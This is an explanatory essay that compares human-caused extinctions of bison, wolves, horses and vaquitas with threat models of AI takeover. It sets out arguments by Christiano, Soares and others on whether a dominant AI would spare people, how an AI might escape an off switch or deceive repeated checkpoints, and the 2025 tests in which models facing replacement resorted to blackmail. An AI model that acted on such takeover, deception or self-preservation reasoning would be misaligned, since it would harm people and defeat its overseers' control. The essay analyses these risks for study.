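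A threat model also requires that the harm spread, that people fail to stop it, and that any survivors be unable to recover. Some people might survive even a catastrophe that destroyed a civilisation, because people live all over the world in very different conditions. Each step needs its own evidence. The tests of 2025 and 2026 support the first step of several threat models, that an AI will sometimes sacrifice what its instructions leave out or act against someone who stands in its way. They provide much less evidence about whether such a system could do so on a large scale while people were trying to stop it.

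| Cause | Animal case | AI threat model | Closeness of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat removal | Wolves | An AI kills people because they could switch it off, resist it or build a rival | Close while the AI is only slightly stronger than people; weaker for scattered survivors who could not build a rival |
| Harvest | Bison | An AI uses bodies and other living things as fuel or material | Weak, because people are a poor source of both |
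| Habitat conversion | Prairie herds and Bornean orangutans | An AI's industry takes the land, sunlight and climate that people need, or people can no longer afford to live in an AI economy | Closest, because it needs neither hostility nor any use for people |
| Side effect | Vaquitas | An AI carries out plans in which people play no part | Close for an AI so powerful that it can ignore people; poor for one that must still avoid being caught |

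## Why some species were spared, and whether an AI would spare people

By 1890 hunters could easily have killed every bison left on the Great Plains, and by 1960 American farmers had almost no work for horses. Both species survived because some people wanted them to. Wolves later returned to places where ranchers had wiped them out, for much the same reason. People who doubt that AI would kill everyone often hope for something similar, since an AI that cared about people even slightly might leave them alone if it had to give up very little to do so.

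### The last bison

The first people to protect bison were mostly ranchers. Charles Goodnight of Texas began catching calves in the late 1870s, reportedly at the urging of his wife, Mary Ann. In 1884 Michel Pablo and Charles Allard bought about a dozen bison on the Flathead reservation in Montana and bred them into a herd of several hundred. The ranchers acted partly out of sentiment and partly for money. Goodnight crossed bison with cattle, hoping to get a hardier beef animal, and zoos and collectors paid well for live bison once they were rare. A rancher who fenced in a cow also owned her calves, so he had a reason to spare her that hide hunters on the open range had lacked.

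Yellowstone National Park had the only wild bison herd left in the United States. In 1894 Congress made it a crime to kill the park's animals, but by 1902 poachers had left only about two dozen bison. The park then bought 21 more from ranchers' herds.

In 1905 William Hornaday, Theodore Roosevelt and other prominent Americans founded the American Bison Society. Hornaday, who had gone to Montana to shoot bison for a museum in 1886, now ran the Bronx Zoo. Isenberg told BackStory that the society put fewer than a hundred bison on a few small preserves, where tourists could see them, and declared its job done. The herds were so small that genetic abnormalities appeared within a few generations, though the society's members had assumed that any animal that survived the slaughter must be among the fittest of its species. The first herd, which went from the Bronx to Oklahoma in 1907, had 15 animals.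 A herd that stays at 15 breeding adults loses about 3% of its genetic variation each generation.

Isenberg also explains the timing of the rescue. In the 1870s many white Americans welcomed the slaughter, because bison fed the Native nations and got in the way of farms and ranches. They became nostalgic about bison only after the government forced those nations onto reservations. Roosevelt thought city life was making men soft and that a taste of the frontier would do them good.

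Bison are no longer in danger of extinction. Isenberg estimates that there are between half a million and a million in the United States, but ranchers raise nearly all of them for meat, and only 10,000 to 15,000 live on public preserves. He observes that Americans get upset about the killing of Yellowstone's bison but not about the killing of ranch bison, which are biologically the same.

Even Yellowstone's bison live within limits that people set. The National Park Service's *Yellowstone Resources and Issues Handbook* (2026) reports about 5,300 bison in August 2025, and *Yellowstone National Park could increase bison removal* (Hansen, 2026) puts the current number at about 6,000. The park wants between 3,500 and 6,000, and advocacy groups say it plans to remove 1,500. It doesn't let bison roam freely outside its borders, partly because they compete with cattle for grass and might infect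 them with brucellosis, a bacterial disease. Hansen notes that nobody has documented a case of bison giving brucellosis to cattle. Elk also carry the disease, but they can move freely across the park's borders.

Conservation groups are suing over Yellowstone's plan, arguing that the park could hold 10,000 bison. Montana and the Interior Department have asked the court to dismiss the case (Yellowstone Public Radio, *Montana and U.S. seek dismissal of Yellowstone bison lawsuit*, 2026). Elsewhere in Montana, a federal court temporarily stopped the Trump administration from removing hundreds of bison from public land (Learn, *Judge blocks bison removal from public lands in Montana*, 2026).

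### The return of wolves

Saving the bison at first made things worse for wolves. According to the Lovell Chronicle, visitors came to Yellowstone to see bison and elk, and after reports that wolves were attacking bison calves, officials told park employees to kill wolves whenever they could. The National Park Service's *History of Wolf Management* says people killed at least 136 wolves in the park between 1914 and 1926.

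In the 1960s the Park Service decided to let animal populations, including predators, regulate themselves. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, with only four House members voting against the final bill, and by 1978 the law covered wolves throughout the lower 48 states. Protection alone brought some wolves back. Packs from Canada settled in northwestern Montana during the 1980s, and 50 to 60 wolves lived there by 1994.

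To speed up the recovery, biologists caught wolves in Canada and took 14 to Yellowstone in January 1995 and another 17 in January 1996. They kept the wolves in pens guarded by rangers before releasing them. The National Park Service's *Wolf Ecology* gives a higher total of 41 because it includes wolves from Montana and runs to 1997. The government classed the released wolves as an "experimental population", which gave officials more freedom to deal with any that caused trouble. In 1997 a judge ruled that the programme broke the law and ordered the wolves' removal, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2000.

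The recovery target was at least 300 wolves and 30 breeding pairs in the northern Rocky Mountains for three years in a row. The wolves met it, and their legal status has been in dispute since. The table draws on the National Park Service and OPB's *Trump's removal of wolf protections would change little in the Pacific Northwest* (2026).

| Year | Change in federal protection |
|---|---|
| 2008 and 2009 | The government twice removes protection in much of the northern Rockies, and lawsuits restore it both times |
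| 2011 | Congress removes protection in Montana, Idaho and the eastern third of Oregon and Washington |
| 2017 | Wyoming's wolves lose protection after years of lawsuits |
| 2020 | The government removes protection in most other states, and a court overturns the decision in 2022 |
| 2026 | President Trump orders a new review |

Trump's order of September 4, 2026 gave the interior secretary 90 days to decide whether gray wolves and Mexican wolves had recovered enough to lose protection (McKean 2026, *After Riling Cattle Ranchers, Trump Offers Up Wolf Delisting*). The order also directs officials to make it easier to kill wolves when they consider this necessary, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The secretary had not decided when George-Griffin (2026) reported on the review on November 20 in *Gray wolves could soon be removed from endangered species list*. A change in federal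 law would make little difference in Oregon and Washington, because both states have their own rules protecting wolves, but the order tells federal agencies to encourage states to drop such rules.

Yellowstone's wolf population is small enough that one bad year can reduce it greatly. The park had 84 wolves in eight packs at the end of 2025, down from 108 a year earlier, according to the International Wolf Center's *Yellowstone National Park wolf population declined in 2025*. Distemper, a virus that also infects dogs, was probably spreading through the region. Only 17% of the park's pups survived the year, the Sierra Club reports in *An Old Disease Decimates the Wolves of Yellowstone*.

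### Protection after the conflict

Bison and wolves won broad protection only after they were no longer much of an obstacle. Laws that might have saved the bison herds failed in the 1870s, while the Army was still fighting people who depended on bison. Preserves became popular once those wars were over and cattle occupied the plains. Congress voted almost unanimously for the Endangered Species Act when hardly any American ranchers had wolves nearby. After wolves returned and were eating calves again, Congress removed protection from many of them.

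The 1995 release of wolves fits this pattern less well. Officials brought wolves back because much of the public wanted them, even though they knew the wolves would kill some livestock and many ranchers objected. That is better evidence of concern for a species than the American Bison Society's small preserves, which inconvenienced almost no one. But most people who wanted wolves didn't own cattle, so they had little to lose.

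The ranchers' losses are also small overall. The Wyoming Game and Fish Department's *Wyoming Gray Wolf Monitoring and Management 2025 Annual Report* (2026) confirmed that wolves killed or injured 33 cattle, 25 sheep and a miniature horse in the state that year. Wyoming has more than a million cattle, so even if ranchers never found most of the animals that wolves killed, the losses would be a tiny share of the state's herd, though they can be serious for a particular rancher. Agencies and members of the public killed 49 wolves in response to the attacks. *Trump Targets Big Bad Wolves* (Bolster and Aldhous, 2026) says that wolves kill few cattle but that ranchers still support ending federal protection.

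In both cases, people also restored far fewer animals than they had destroyed. They decide how many may live in each place and kill those that go beyond the limits.

### Horses

Horses declined differently, because people had kept them for work. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Farmers bought tractors, bred fewer foals and sold many of the older animals for slaughter, though nobody campaigned against horses. Feeding horses had taken roughly a quarter of the country's cropland, so farmers who no longer needed them could use that land to grow something to sell.

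The country now has nearly 7 million horses, mostly because people enjoy riding them, racing them or having them around. Soares uses horses to answer the objection that humans have not killed all the cows. Cows are useful for now, he argues, but their numbers might also collapse if people learned to grow meat in laboratories. By the same reasoning, an AI might keep people while it needed their work, but after that their survival would depend on whether it liked them.

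Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data looks forward to laboratory meat because it would free pasture for wild mammals. In 2020 Singapore became the first country to allow its sale. Laboratory meat would have to be cheaper than ordinary meat to make much difference. If it were, farmers would keep fewer cattle, and people would give up less by leaving land to wild animals.

### The price of sparing people

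Christiano makes a similar argument about AI. He estimates that an AI that had taken over would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. It would mainly lose time by sparing people. He guesses that growing slowly enough to keep the Earth livable would delay it by something like a month.

A month's delay matters to an AI that wants as much as possible, because the universe is expanding. Each year, roughly one five-billionth of the galaxies now within reach move out of reach for good. The AI would lose about 17 trillionths of everything it could ever have if it waited a month, and about half a trillionth if it waited a day.

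The price is much higher for an AI that cannot reach so far.

| What the AI can reach | What it gives up for people | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's surface | The farmland and pasture that people use now | About 9% |
| All the sun's light | The light that falls on the Earth | About half a billionth |
| Distant galaxies | One month of expansion | About 17 trillionths |

Let s be the share that the AI gives up. If everything it could have counts as 1, and w is the weight that it puts on humanity's survival, then sparing people is worth 1 − s + w to the AI and killing them is worth 1. It spares them if

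w > s

An AI with a w of one millionth would give up a month of expansion to spare people, since its w is about 60,000 times the loss from the delay. The same AI would take their farmland if it expected never to leave the Earth. If it had no rivals and could wait, sparing the farmland would delay its expansion only briefly. In a war with another AI it might not be able to wait, which is one reason Christiano considers such wars the most likely cause of mass death after a takeover.

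An indifferent optimizer gives people's survival zero weight (w = 0), so it kills them for any gain, however small. Reducing what the AI loses by sparing people does not help unless it cares about them at least slightly or has something to gain by keeping them.

Christiano thinks most people would pay far more than a trillionth of what they have for things they hardly care about. A trillionth of the world's output is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on respecting gods they don't believe in. This example is an imperfect guide to what an AI would do, because among eight billion people somebody will pay $100 for almost anything. But the point also holds for one person. A trillionth of a year is about 30 millionths of a second, and anyone who takes a second to step around a beetle gives up more than 30,000 times that much time.

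He also doubts that anyone can be confident an AI would have no such concern. Training seems to produce a messy collection of preferences, and an AI would have had a lot to do with the civilisation that made it, so it could end up caring slightly about that civilisation in many ways. Some of these would be bad for people, since an AI that slightly disliked humanity could act on that as easily as one that slightly liked it.

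#### Sparing people for a reward

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if it expected someone to reward it for doing so. If t is the value of the reward, the condition becomes w + t > s. Because s is so small, even a tiny t could be enough.

Christiano suggests that if humanity survives and does well, it could later run simulations of AIs that believe they have defeated their makers, and give resources to those that treat the losers kindly. An AI that really had won could not rule out being in such a simulation, so even a very small chance of a reward might be worth a month's delay.

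Soares thinks it more plausible that an AI would scan human brains before destroying them and sell the scans to aliens who felt sorry for us. He counts that as humanity dying. He says that people who ask why an AI wouldn't leave them alone are not usually thinking of aliens who would pay to put them in a zoo. Either idea is hard to assess.

### Whether slight concern is easier to create

Soares replies that getting an AI to care about people a tiny bit is almost as hard as getting it to share human values completely. He thinks the hard part is getting the AI to care about the right thing. If developers knew how to give people's real welfare a millionth of the weight in an AI's values, they could presumably increase that weight. Without that knowledge, they would get an AI that valued something else, and changing the weight would not fix that.

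This is a good argument against relying on developers to add a little kindness on purpose. It is weaker against Christiano, who expects some concern to arise by accident. Soares himself considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something similar to humans. But he expects such an AI to create an improved version of what it cared about, which he doesn't count as sparing people.

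*Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes the human wish to preserve nature as a "weird contingent drive" that an AI has no particular reason to share. The wish is also selective. People campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little attention. Many people would happily see malaria mosquitoes disappear, and few would want to keep the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living animals from the inside, exactly as it is. The United States is building factories to breed sterile screwworm flies, so that wild flies that mate with them have no young.

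An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might be just as selective. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine it finding some human states of mind as unpleasant as people find the screwworm's habits, and breeding people without loneliness or music. People have already done something like this to wolves, by breeding their descendants into dogs that are friendlier, smaller or better at herding sheep. The world has perhaps a quarter of a million wolves and several hundred million dogs.

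Christiano's figures make this worry more serious. If keeping people alive takes almost none of an AI's resources, changing them may take almost none either. Suppose the AI values people as they are at one millionth of its resources and an edited version at two millionths. It would then edit them unless editing took more than a millionth of its resources. A slight preference is enough to save people only if the AI prefers them roughly as they are.

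Still, an AI that learned about people from their own writing might also learn that they would object to being edited, and give that some weight. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that nobody can predict what such an AI would prefer. Their argument is a reason not to count on survival, but it doesn't show that an AI with some concern for people would harm them.

### When people cared and animals still died

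The history partly supports Christiano. People have kept horses long after they stopped needing them, and they have brought wolves back at some cost to ranchers. Richer societies can afford more of this, and an AI that had taken over would be far richer than any society.

But many people cared about bison in the 1870s, and the government still passed neither a law to protect them nor a tax on hides, either of which might have saved millions. Mexico's $74 million in compensation to fishing crews did not save the vaquita, and only about ten are left. That sum was about a millionth of the world's output in 2015, a thousand times the higher of Christiano's two figures. By his measure, people have often cared enough about a species and still failed to protect it.

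One reason is that the people who cared were seldom the ones doing the killing. The members of Congress who voted to protect bison, for example, had no control over the hunters. If a single AI controlled everything, any concern it had for people would guide all its machines, so a very small w could do more for people than the sympathy of millions of Americans did for bison.

If several AIs shared power, one that cared about people might hold back while others took the land, just as a fishing crew that gives up its gillnets leaves more shrimp for crews that don't. The AIs might agree on a rule to spare people, which would take only a billionth of their resources, but each would have to trust the others or check that they complied.

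Americans protected the remaining bison only after they had fought the Native nations and taken their land. An AI might do the same, killing people while it was weak enough to fear them, then protecting the survivors once they were harmless. Fewer than 1,000 of the 25 to 30 million bison survived. The same share of humanity would be about 300,000 people.

Late protection also works only if some of the species are still alive. Ranchers had a few bison calves to start with, and biologists could bring wolves from Canada. If an AI began to care about people only after the last one had died, it would have at most their records and DNA to work with.

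## Where the comparison fails

Almost all the animals described so far were large, and people wanted them dead or wanted their bodies or land. Critics of the comparison object that this is a biased sample. People ignore plankton, avoid jellyfish, and look after bees because bees pollinate crops. They ignore, avoid or look after far more species than they have ever wiped out, so an AI that treated people as people treat a typical species would probably leave them alone.

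The critics add that greater power need not make an agent more destructive. Divers with a device that could electrocute every jellyfish in the sea could use it on just the one in their way, which would be less trouble. A more capable AI would find it easier to kill people, but also to avoid them or make a deal with them. This is a fair point about threats, but it is weaker for land, because an AI that wants a whole field can't get it by avoiding the people who farm it.

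### How many species people have wiped out

The IUCN's 2026 Red List counts 96 mammal species as extinct since 1500, or 1.6% of the roughly 6,000 it has assessed. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found the same percentage for mammal genera, which are groups of closely related species. Less than 0.5% of all the plant and animal genera the IUCN has assessed have died out.

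The IUCN is slow to declare a species extinct, partly because people stop protecting a species once they believe it is gone. Fräßdorf (2026), in *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct*, reports that six Australian mammals joined the list in July, although none has been recorded since 1965. According to a commenter on Raemon's *How many species has humanity driven extinct?* (2025), the IUCN thinks another 1,381 species of all kinds are probably extinct but still lists them as critically endangered. For mammals, adding the 29 species that the IUCN calls "possibly extinct" raises the extinct share only to 2%.

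The starting date matters much more, because most of the largest land mammals had already died out by 1500, including 46 of the 57 plant-eaters that weighed a tonne or more. Svenning and colleagues note that very few mammals weighing between 1 and 9 kilograms disappeared in the same period. Most of the 96 recent losses were small animals such as rats, bats and bandicoots, but there were more small species to begin with.

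Larger species are still more likely to be threatened with extinction. About 26% of all mammal species are threatened, but Svenning and colleagues put the share at 47% for those weighing 10 kilograms or more. According to Live Science's *Humans Are Eating Most of Earth's Largest Animals to Extinction*, 21% of all vertebrate species are threatened, compared with 59% of the very large species that Ripple and colleagues studied.

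Many large species that survived also lost most of their numbers. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used DNA to estimate each species' effective population size, roughly the number of breeding animals, more than 100,000 years ago. A species' total population is usually seven to ten times its effective population size. For the typical species in the study, today's total was about equal to the ancient breeding number, and 49 of 99 species had fallen below it. If the usual ratio held in the past, the typical species has lost 85 to 90% of its animals.

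The share of species lost is 1.6% or 81%, depending on the animals and the period. The critics are right that the lower figure describes a typical mammal since 1500, but it may not apply to people, who are not typical mammals.

### Which animals people resemble

People are large and breed slowly. An average adult weighs more than a wolf, and the world's population has never grown much faster than 2% a year, while a healthy herd of elephants can grow by about 6%. People also live on the land an AI would be most likely to use, because it has flat ground, fresh water and power lines.

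In other ways people are more like coyotes, which survived an enormous campaign of killing because they could live almost anywhere. There are eight billion people, spread across every continent and climate, and they can eat almost anything. Species that die out usually have small ranges. According to *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*, islands make up less than 7% of the world's land but account for about 70% of known extinctions since 1500. Of the 21 mammal genera that Wiens and Saban list as extinct, 17 lived only on islands.

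Intelligence may help too. Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* cites a study that found more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out during the late ice-age extinctions. Unlike mammoths, people can also work out what is killing them and tell everyone else.

Large numbers alone do little to protect a species. Billions of passenger pigeons lived in North America in the early nineteenth century, and the last one died in 1914. A wide range protects a species only if the danger doesn't cover all of it. Wolves could return to Yellowstone because the ranchers' campaign had not wiped them out in Canada, but if an AI's industry overheated the whole planet, people would have no such refuge.

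Most people depend on farms, and before farming the world fed only a few million. If a catastrophe ended farming and the land could again support only four million people, one person in 2,000 would survive. People's numbers and range make extinction less likely than it was for large animals, especially from war or deliberate killing, but they would not prevent an enormous loss of life.

### Whether intelligence decides which species survive

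The argument that AI will be a "second species" assumes that more intelligent species displace less intelligent ones. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine Noema in 2023, deny that intelligence is the main factor. In the late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, plants spread across the land and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped to cause the extinction of three quarters of all species, including many that were probably more intelligent than plants.

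Richards and colleagues also know of no species besides humans that has driven a less intelligent one to extinction. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff quotes a similar observation by Carlsmith that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

Defenders of the comparison reply that the gaps in intelligence between other species were too small to outweigh advantages such as strength or poison. Australia's cane toads, for example, killed many of the predators that ate them because those predators had no resistance to the toads' poison. Humans are far enough ahead of other animals for intelligence to outweigh such advantages. An unarmed person would lose a fight with a lion, but people working together can make rifles, track animals and chase them in vehicles. On this view, the danger comes from a very large gap in intelligence, and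 a species only slightly cleverer than a rhino would never have endangered rhinos.

This reply accounts for the chimpanzees and mice, but it makes the comparison rest on a single example of a very large gap and leaves open which human abilities mattered. Steinhardt attributes hunters' success to their varied diet, their tools and their ability to work together. AI systems might have equivalents to some of these advantages. They can copy themselves, and Steinhardt thinks developers could train them to coordinate in groups of any size, whereas humans evolved to cooperate in groups of about 150.

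The Devonian plants are also poor evidence that people are safe. They had no goals or intelligence, yet they helped kill most other species by changing the air. This counts against the claim that the cleverest species always wins, but it supports the worry that something powerful could make the planet unlivable without competing with anyone, as an AI's industry might by giving off heat. That danger depends on how much industry an AI controls, and intelligence matters mainly as a way to gain that control.

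### Many killers with different aims

An indifferent optimizer has one goal, but the people who killed wolves and bison had many. Montana's ranchers wanted every wolf dead, mine owners didn't want to pay for it, and bounty hunters needed some wolves to survive so they could collect bounties the next year. Generals welcomed the bison's decline while members of Congress tried to protect the herds.

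An AI that controlled everything would have no such disagreements, and it is unclear whether that would have helped the animals. It would probably have been worse for wolves, because no miners would have blocked the bounty and no hunter would have passed off a coyote's skin as a wolf's. It might have been much better for bison. Thousands of hunters who each wanted hides destroyed the herds, while a single owner could have taken 750,000 hides a year indefinitely. What people did to animals is therefore weak evidence about a single AI.

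The decline of large mammals is better evidence about many AI systems, or many companies using them, competing for the same customers and resources than about a single system. Hide hunters ruined their own trade although none of them wanted to, and the gradual disempowerment of humans would work in much the same way.

Whether many powerful agents are safer than one depends on how many it takes to do the damage. Suppose ten governments each control a tenth of a species' range, and each has a 70% chance of wiping it out there. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.7^10, or about 3%, compared with 70% for a single government that controls the whole range. Wolves benefited from this kind of division because Canada did not join Montana's campaign against them.

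The calculation changes if any one agent can ruin the whole planet, for example by releasing a deadly pathogen or too much heat. If each of ten AI systems independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 65%. Animals seldom faced this danger, because no rancher or hunter acting alone could have wiped out a species. The comparison may therefore make competing AIs look safer than they would be.

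### What people can do that wolves could not

People choose what AI systems learn from, test them before release and can withdraw the ones that behave badly, whereas wolves had no influence on what ranchers wanted. Freitas-Groff gives this as a reason estimates based on animals might be too high. How much this control helps depends on how well training and testing work. In the 2025 tests where models were threatened with replacement, many still resorted to blackmail.

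People can also bargain. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate. Ants could clean narrow pipes or inspect places that people can't reach, and people would give them food in return. People and AI systems already share a language, so an AI that wanted something people could provide could offer them something in exchange. Hiring people to collect rare orchids, for instance, might be cheaper for it than building robots for the job.

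People can negotiate, unlike wolves, but a bargain lasts only if both sides have a reason to keep it. The United States broke its treaties with the bison-hunting nations by letting hide hunters in, and once it had won the wars on the plains, those nations could not enforce them. The nations had language, law and skilled negotiators, and still lost the animals they lived on. To hold an AI to a bargain, people would need to have something it continued to want, or some way to punish it for breaking its promises.

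People can switch an AI off, at least while it runs on computers they control. This is the largest difference from the animal cases, but it also makes people a threat to the AI. A wolf could eat a rancher's calves but could never shut down the ranch or start a competing one. People can shut down an AI or build a rival to it, which gives it a reason to remove them that ranchers never had to remove wolves.

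An invented example shows that an off switch could lower or raise the total risk from AI. Suppose that without any human control, there is a 20% chance that a dangerous system escapes and a 20% chance that an escaped system kills everyone, so the total risk is 4%. If an off switch cuts the chance of an escape to 5% but raises the chance that an escaped system kills everyone to 50%, because people are now a threat to it, the total risk falls to 2.5%. But if the switch cuts the chance of an escape only to 10% and the 50% stays the same, the total risk is 5%, which is higher than with no control.

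Most of the benefit comes early, while people can still find and stop a dangerous system. The extra danger comes from systems that have escaped but are still weak enough to need to avoid being caught.

### AI's dependence on human industry

AI systems need people to make their chips, run their power stations and repair their data centres, whereas ranchers did not need wolves. Richards and colleagues argue that AI's dependence on people makes cooperation much more likely than conflict, and they compare it to people's dependence on the plants that produce oxygen.

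They accept that the dependence could end. If machines did all the mining, shipping, chip-making and building, and managed the supply chains, a superintelligent AI might decide that people were a drain on resources. In 2023 they thought this level of automation would take a long time, because robots were improving much more slowly than software. They also argued that people would have a chance to intervene at each major step towards it.

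Several checkpoints are much safer than one if they fail independently. If an AI has a 50% chance of getting past each of five, its chance of getting past all five is about 3%. But if it can use the same deception every time, its chance stays close to 50%. Companies and governments also have reasons to rush, since whoever automates first gains an advantage over rivals.

Animals provide some support for the idea that people are safer if an AI depends on them. Steinhardt points out that predators rarely wipe out their prey, because when the prey becomes scarce the predators starve and the prey recovers. The same is true of most diseases that infect only one species. Human hunters were an exception because they could live on deer and plants while the last mammoths disappeared. An AI that needs people is like a predator with only one kind of prey, but robots that could replace workers would end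 that dependence.

An AI's dependence on people can fail to protect them even while it lasts. Hide hunters depended on bison and killed them anyway, and competing AI systems could do the same to the people they all relied on. A single AI might need only the people who keep its industry running, perhaps a few million out of eight billion. A faulty system can also do harm without any plan for surviving it. Richards and colleagues consider mass deaths more likely to come from a flawed, not very intelligent AI, for instance through a mistake in control of nuclear weapons, than from a superintelligent one.

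An AI's dependence on people also makes its behaviour harder to interpret. A system that needs people has reason to cooperate whether it intends to keep them or to get rid of them later. Years of good behaviour would therefore reveal little about what it would do once robots could replace people. For now, this dependence gives people time, but the faster companies automate their factories, the less time there will be.

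### How much evidence the extinctions provide

Suppose that someone who knows nothing about extinctions thinks there is a 10% chance that a highly capable AI would destroy humanity. This person then learns that humans have wiped out other animals. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

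A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. If the evidence is twice as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the new odds are 2 to 9, a probability of 2 in 11, or about 18%.

Repeating this step for every extinction would be a mistake, because humans caused all of them and so the cases are not independent. Treating twenty extinctions as independent would double the odds twenty times, multiplying them by about a million and raising the probability to 99.999%. But anyone who knew what people had done to the first nineteen species could have made a good guess about the twentieth.

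Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If n observations have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The table uses the result as the number of times to double the odds, which is only a rough method but shows how much correlation matters.

| Correlation between the twenty cases | Independent cases they are worth | Probability after starting at 10% |
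|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 99.999% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 19% |
| 1 | 1 | 18% |

If the correlation between cases were 0.5, even a million extinctions would provide no more evidence than two independent cases, so adding more animals to the list does little to strengthen the argument. The differences between the cases still show when people kill a species and when they stop, but that is evidence about how destruction happens rather than how likely AI is to cause it.

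The estimate depends just as much on the assumption that the evidence is twice as likely if the danger is real, and nobody knows the right ratio. If the danger depends mainly on how developers train their systems, hunters would have killed the mammoths whether or not the danger was real, so the ratio would be close to one and the estimate would stay near 10%. If the danger comes from a general tendency of capable agents to take what weaker ones live on, the extinctions are stronger evidence. A ratio of five would raise the estimate to 36%.

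Evidence about non-human agents would help more than another human case. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by other apes. He roughly estimates that each mammal predator people introduce to an island raises a bird species' chance of extinction by 0.6 percentage points, and that each introduced plant-eating mammal has no effect. These animals don't act on human motives, but they are also much less capable than humans, so they are a poor guide to AI. Tests of AI systems provide more direct evidence.

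### Extinctions as a base rate

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases, and then adjust it for whatever is unusual about the new case. Steinhardt and Freitas-Groff have both tried this with AI.

Steinhardt began with disasters that killed people. Since 1500, eleven events, all of them epidemics, wars or famines, have each killed at least 1% of humanity within ten years, so the chance of such an event is about 2% a year. Larger disasters were rarer in proportion to their size, which puts the chance of one that kills 10% of humanity at about 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years. Extending the pattern to a disaster that kills everyone gives 0.5% over 25 years, although there is no evidence in the data that the pattern holds that far.

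The fossil record suggests that a species has, on average, about a one in a million chance of dying out in any year, or one in 40,000 over 25 years. The chance has varied widely between periods, and it was far higher for large mammals after humans arrived. Steinhardt found that species that cause extinctions usually don't need their victims in order to spread, and that the victims usually haven't adapted to them.

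AI meets the first of these conditions and could come to meet the other, so Steinhardt adds 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, for a total of 15% over 25 years. The 5% comes from counting past events, but the added 10 points are a personal judgement about how closely AI resembles earlier causes of disaster. Steinhardt leaves open whether more intelligent species often drive less intelligent ones to extinction.

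Freitas-Groff used the animal record more directly, asking how many other species die out after a much more capable one appears. Humans are the only clear example, so Freitas-Groff also divided the human figures by eight, the number of great ape species, and by 450, the number of primate species, reasoning that other apes and monkeys are fairly intelligent too and have not caused extinctions. The table's top two rows are Freitas-Groff's, and the last applies the same method to the IUCN's count.

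| Species lost | Humans only | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large animals after humans arrived | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| All mammals, projected for the next 100 years | 16% | 2% | 0.04% |
| All mammals since 1500 | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.004% |

The largest figure is about 14,000 times the smallest. The whole difference comes from choosing which victims and which killers to count, and neither choice has a clearly right answer. Dividing by 450 assumes that AI is no more likely to resemble humans than marmosets, which seems wrong for a system with human abilities or better. Using the human figure undivided generalizes from a single case.

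The forecast also depends on how fast an AI is assumed to act. The losses in the top row took place over about 36,000 years. At that pace, a given species had about a 0.1% chance of dying out in any 50-year period. Freitas-Groff assumes that an AI would act much faster than people did, and so keeps the highest figures almost unchanged in a 50-year forecast.

The combined estimate depends heavily on how the figures are averaged. Freitas-Groff's 50-year figures for this group run from 0 to 67%. The highest is the share of large-animal genera that died out. The weighted average is 6.7%, but the weighted geometric mean, which gives very small values more influence, is 0.5%. With just two estimates, 50% and 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 25%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3%.

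Freitas-Groff also looked at other groups, including asteroids and other natural threats, inventions that once seemed dangerous, and faulty products. Together they suggest a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AI will cause human extinction by 2070, with averages between 0.03% and 4%. The animal record is one of the more worrying groups, and Freitas-Groff gives it the most weight.

The same exercise gives a much higher estimate for loss of control. Freitas-Groff estimates that AI would come to control between 5 and 60% of the resources people have now, with averages of 16 to 26%, based on how much land humans have taken from other species, how much wealth governments and companies hold, and similar measures. These figures are as sensitive to the choice of cases as the others. But they fit what happened to many of the large mammals that survived, whose populations fell by more than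 half and which lost much of their land.
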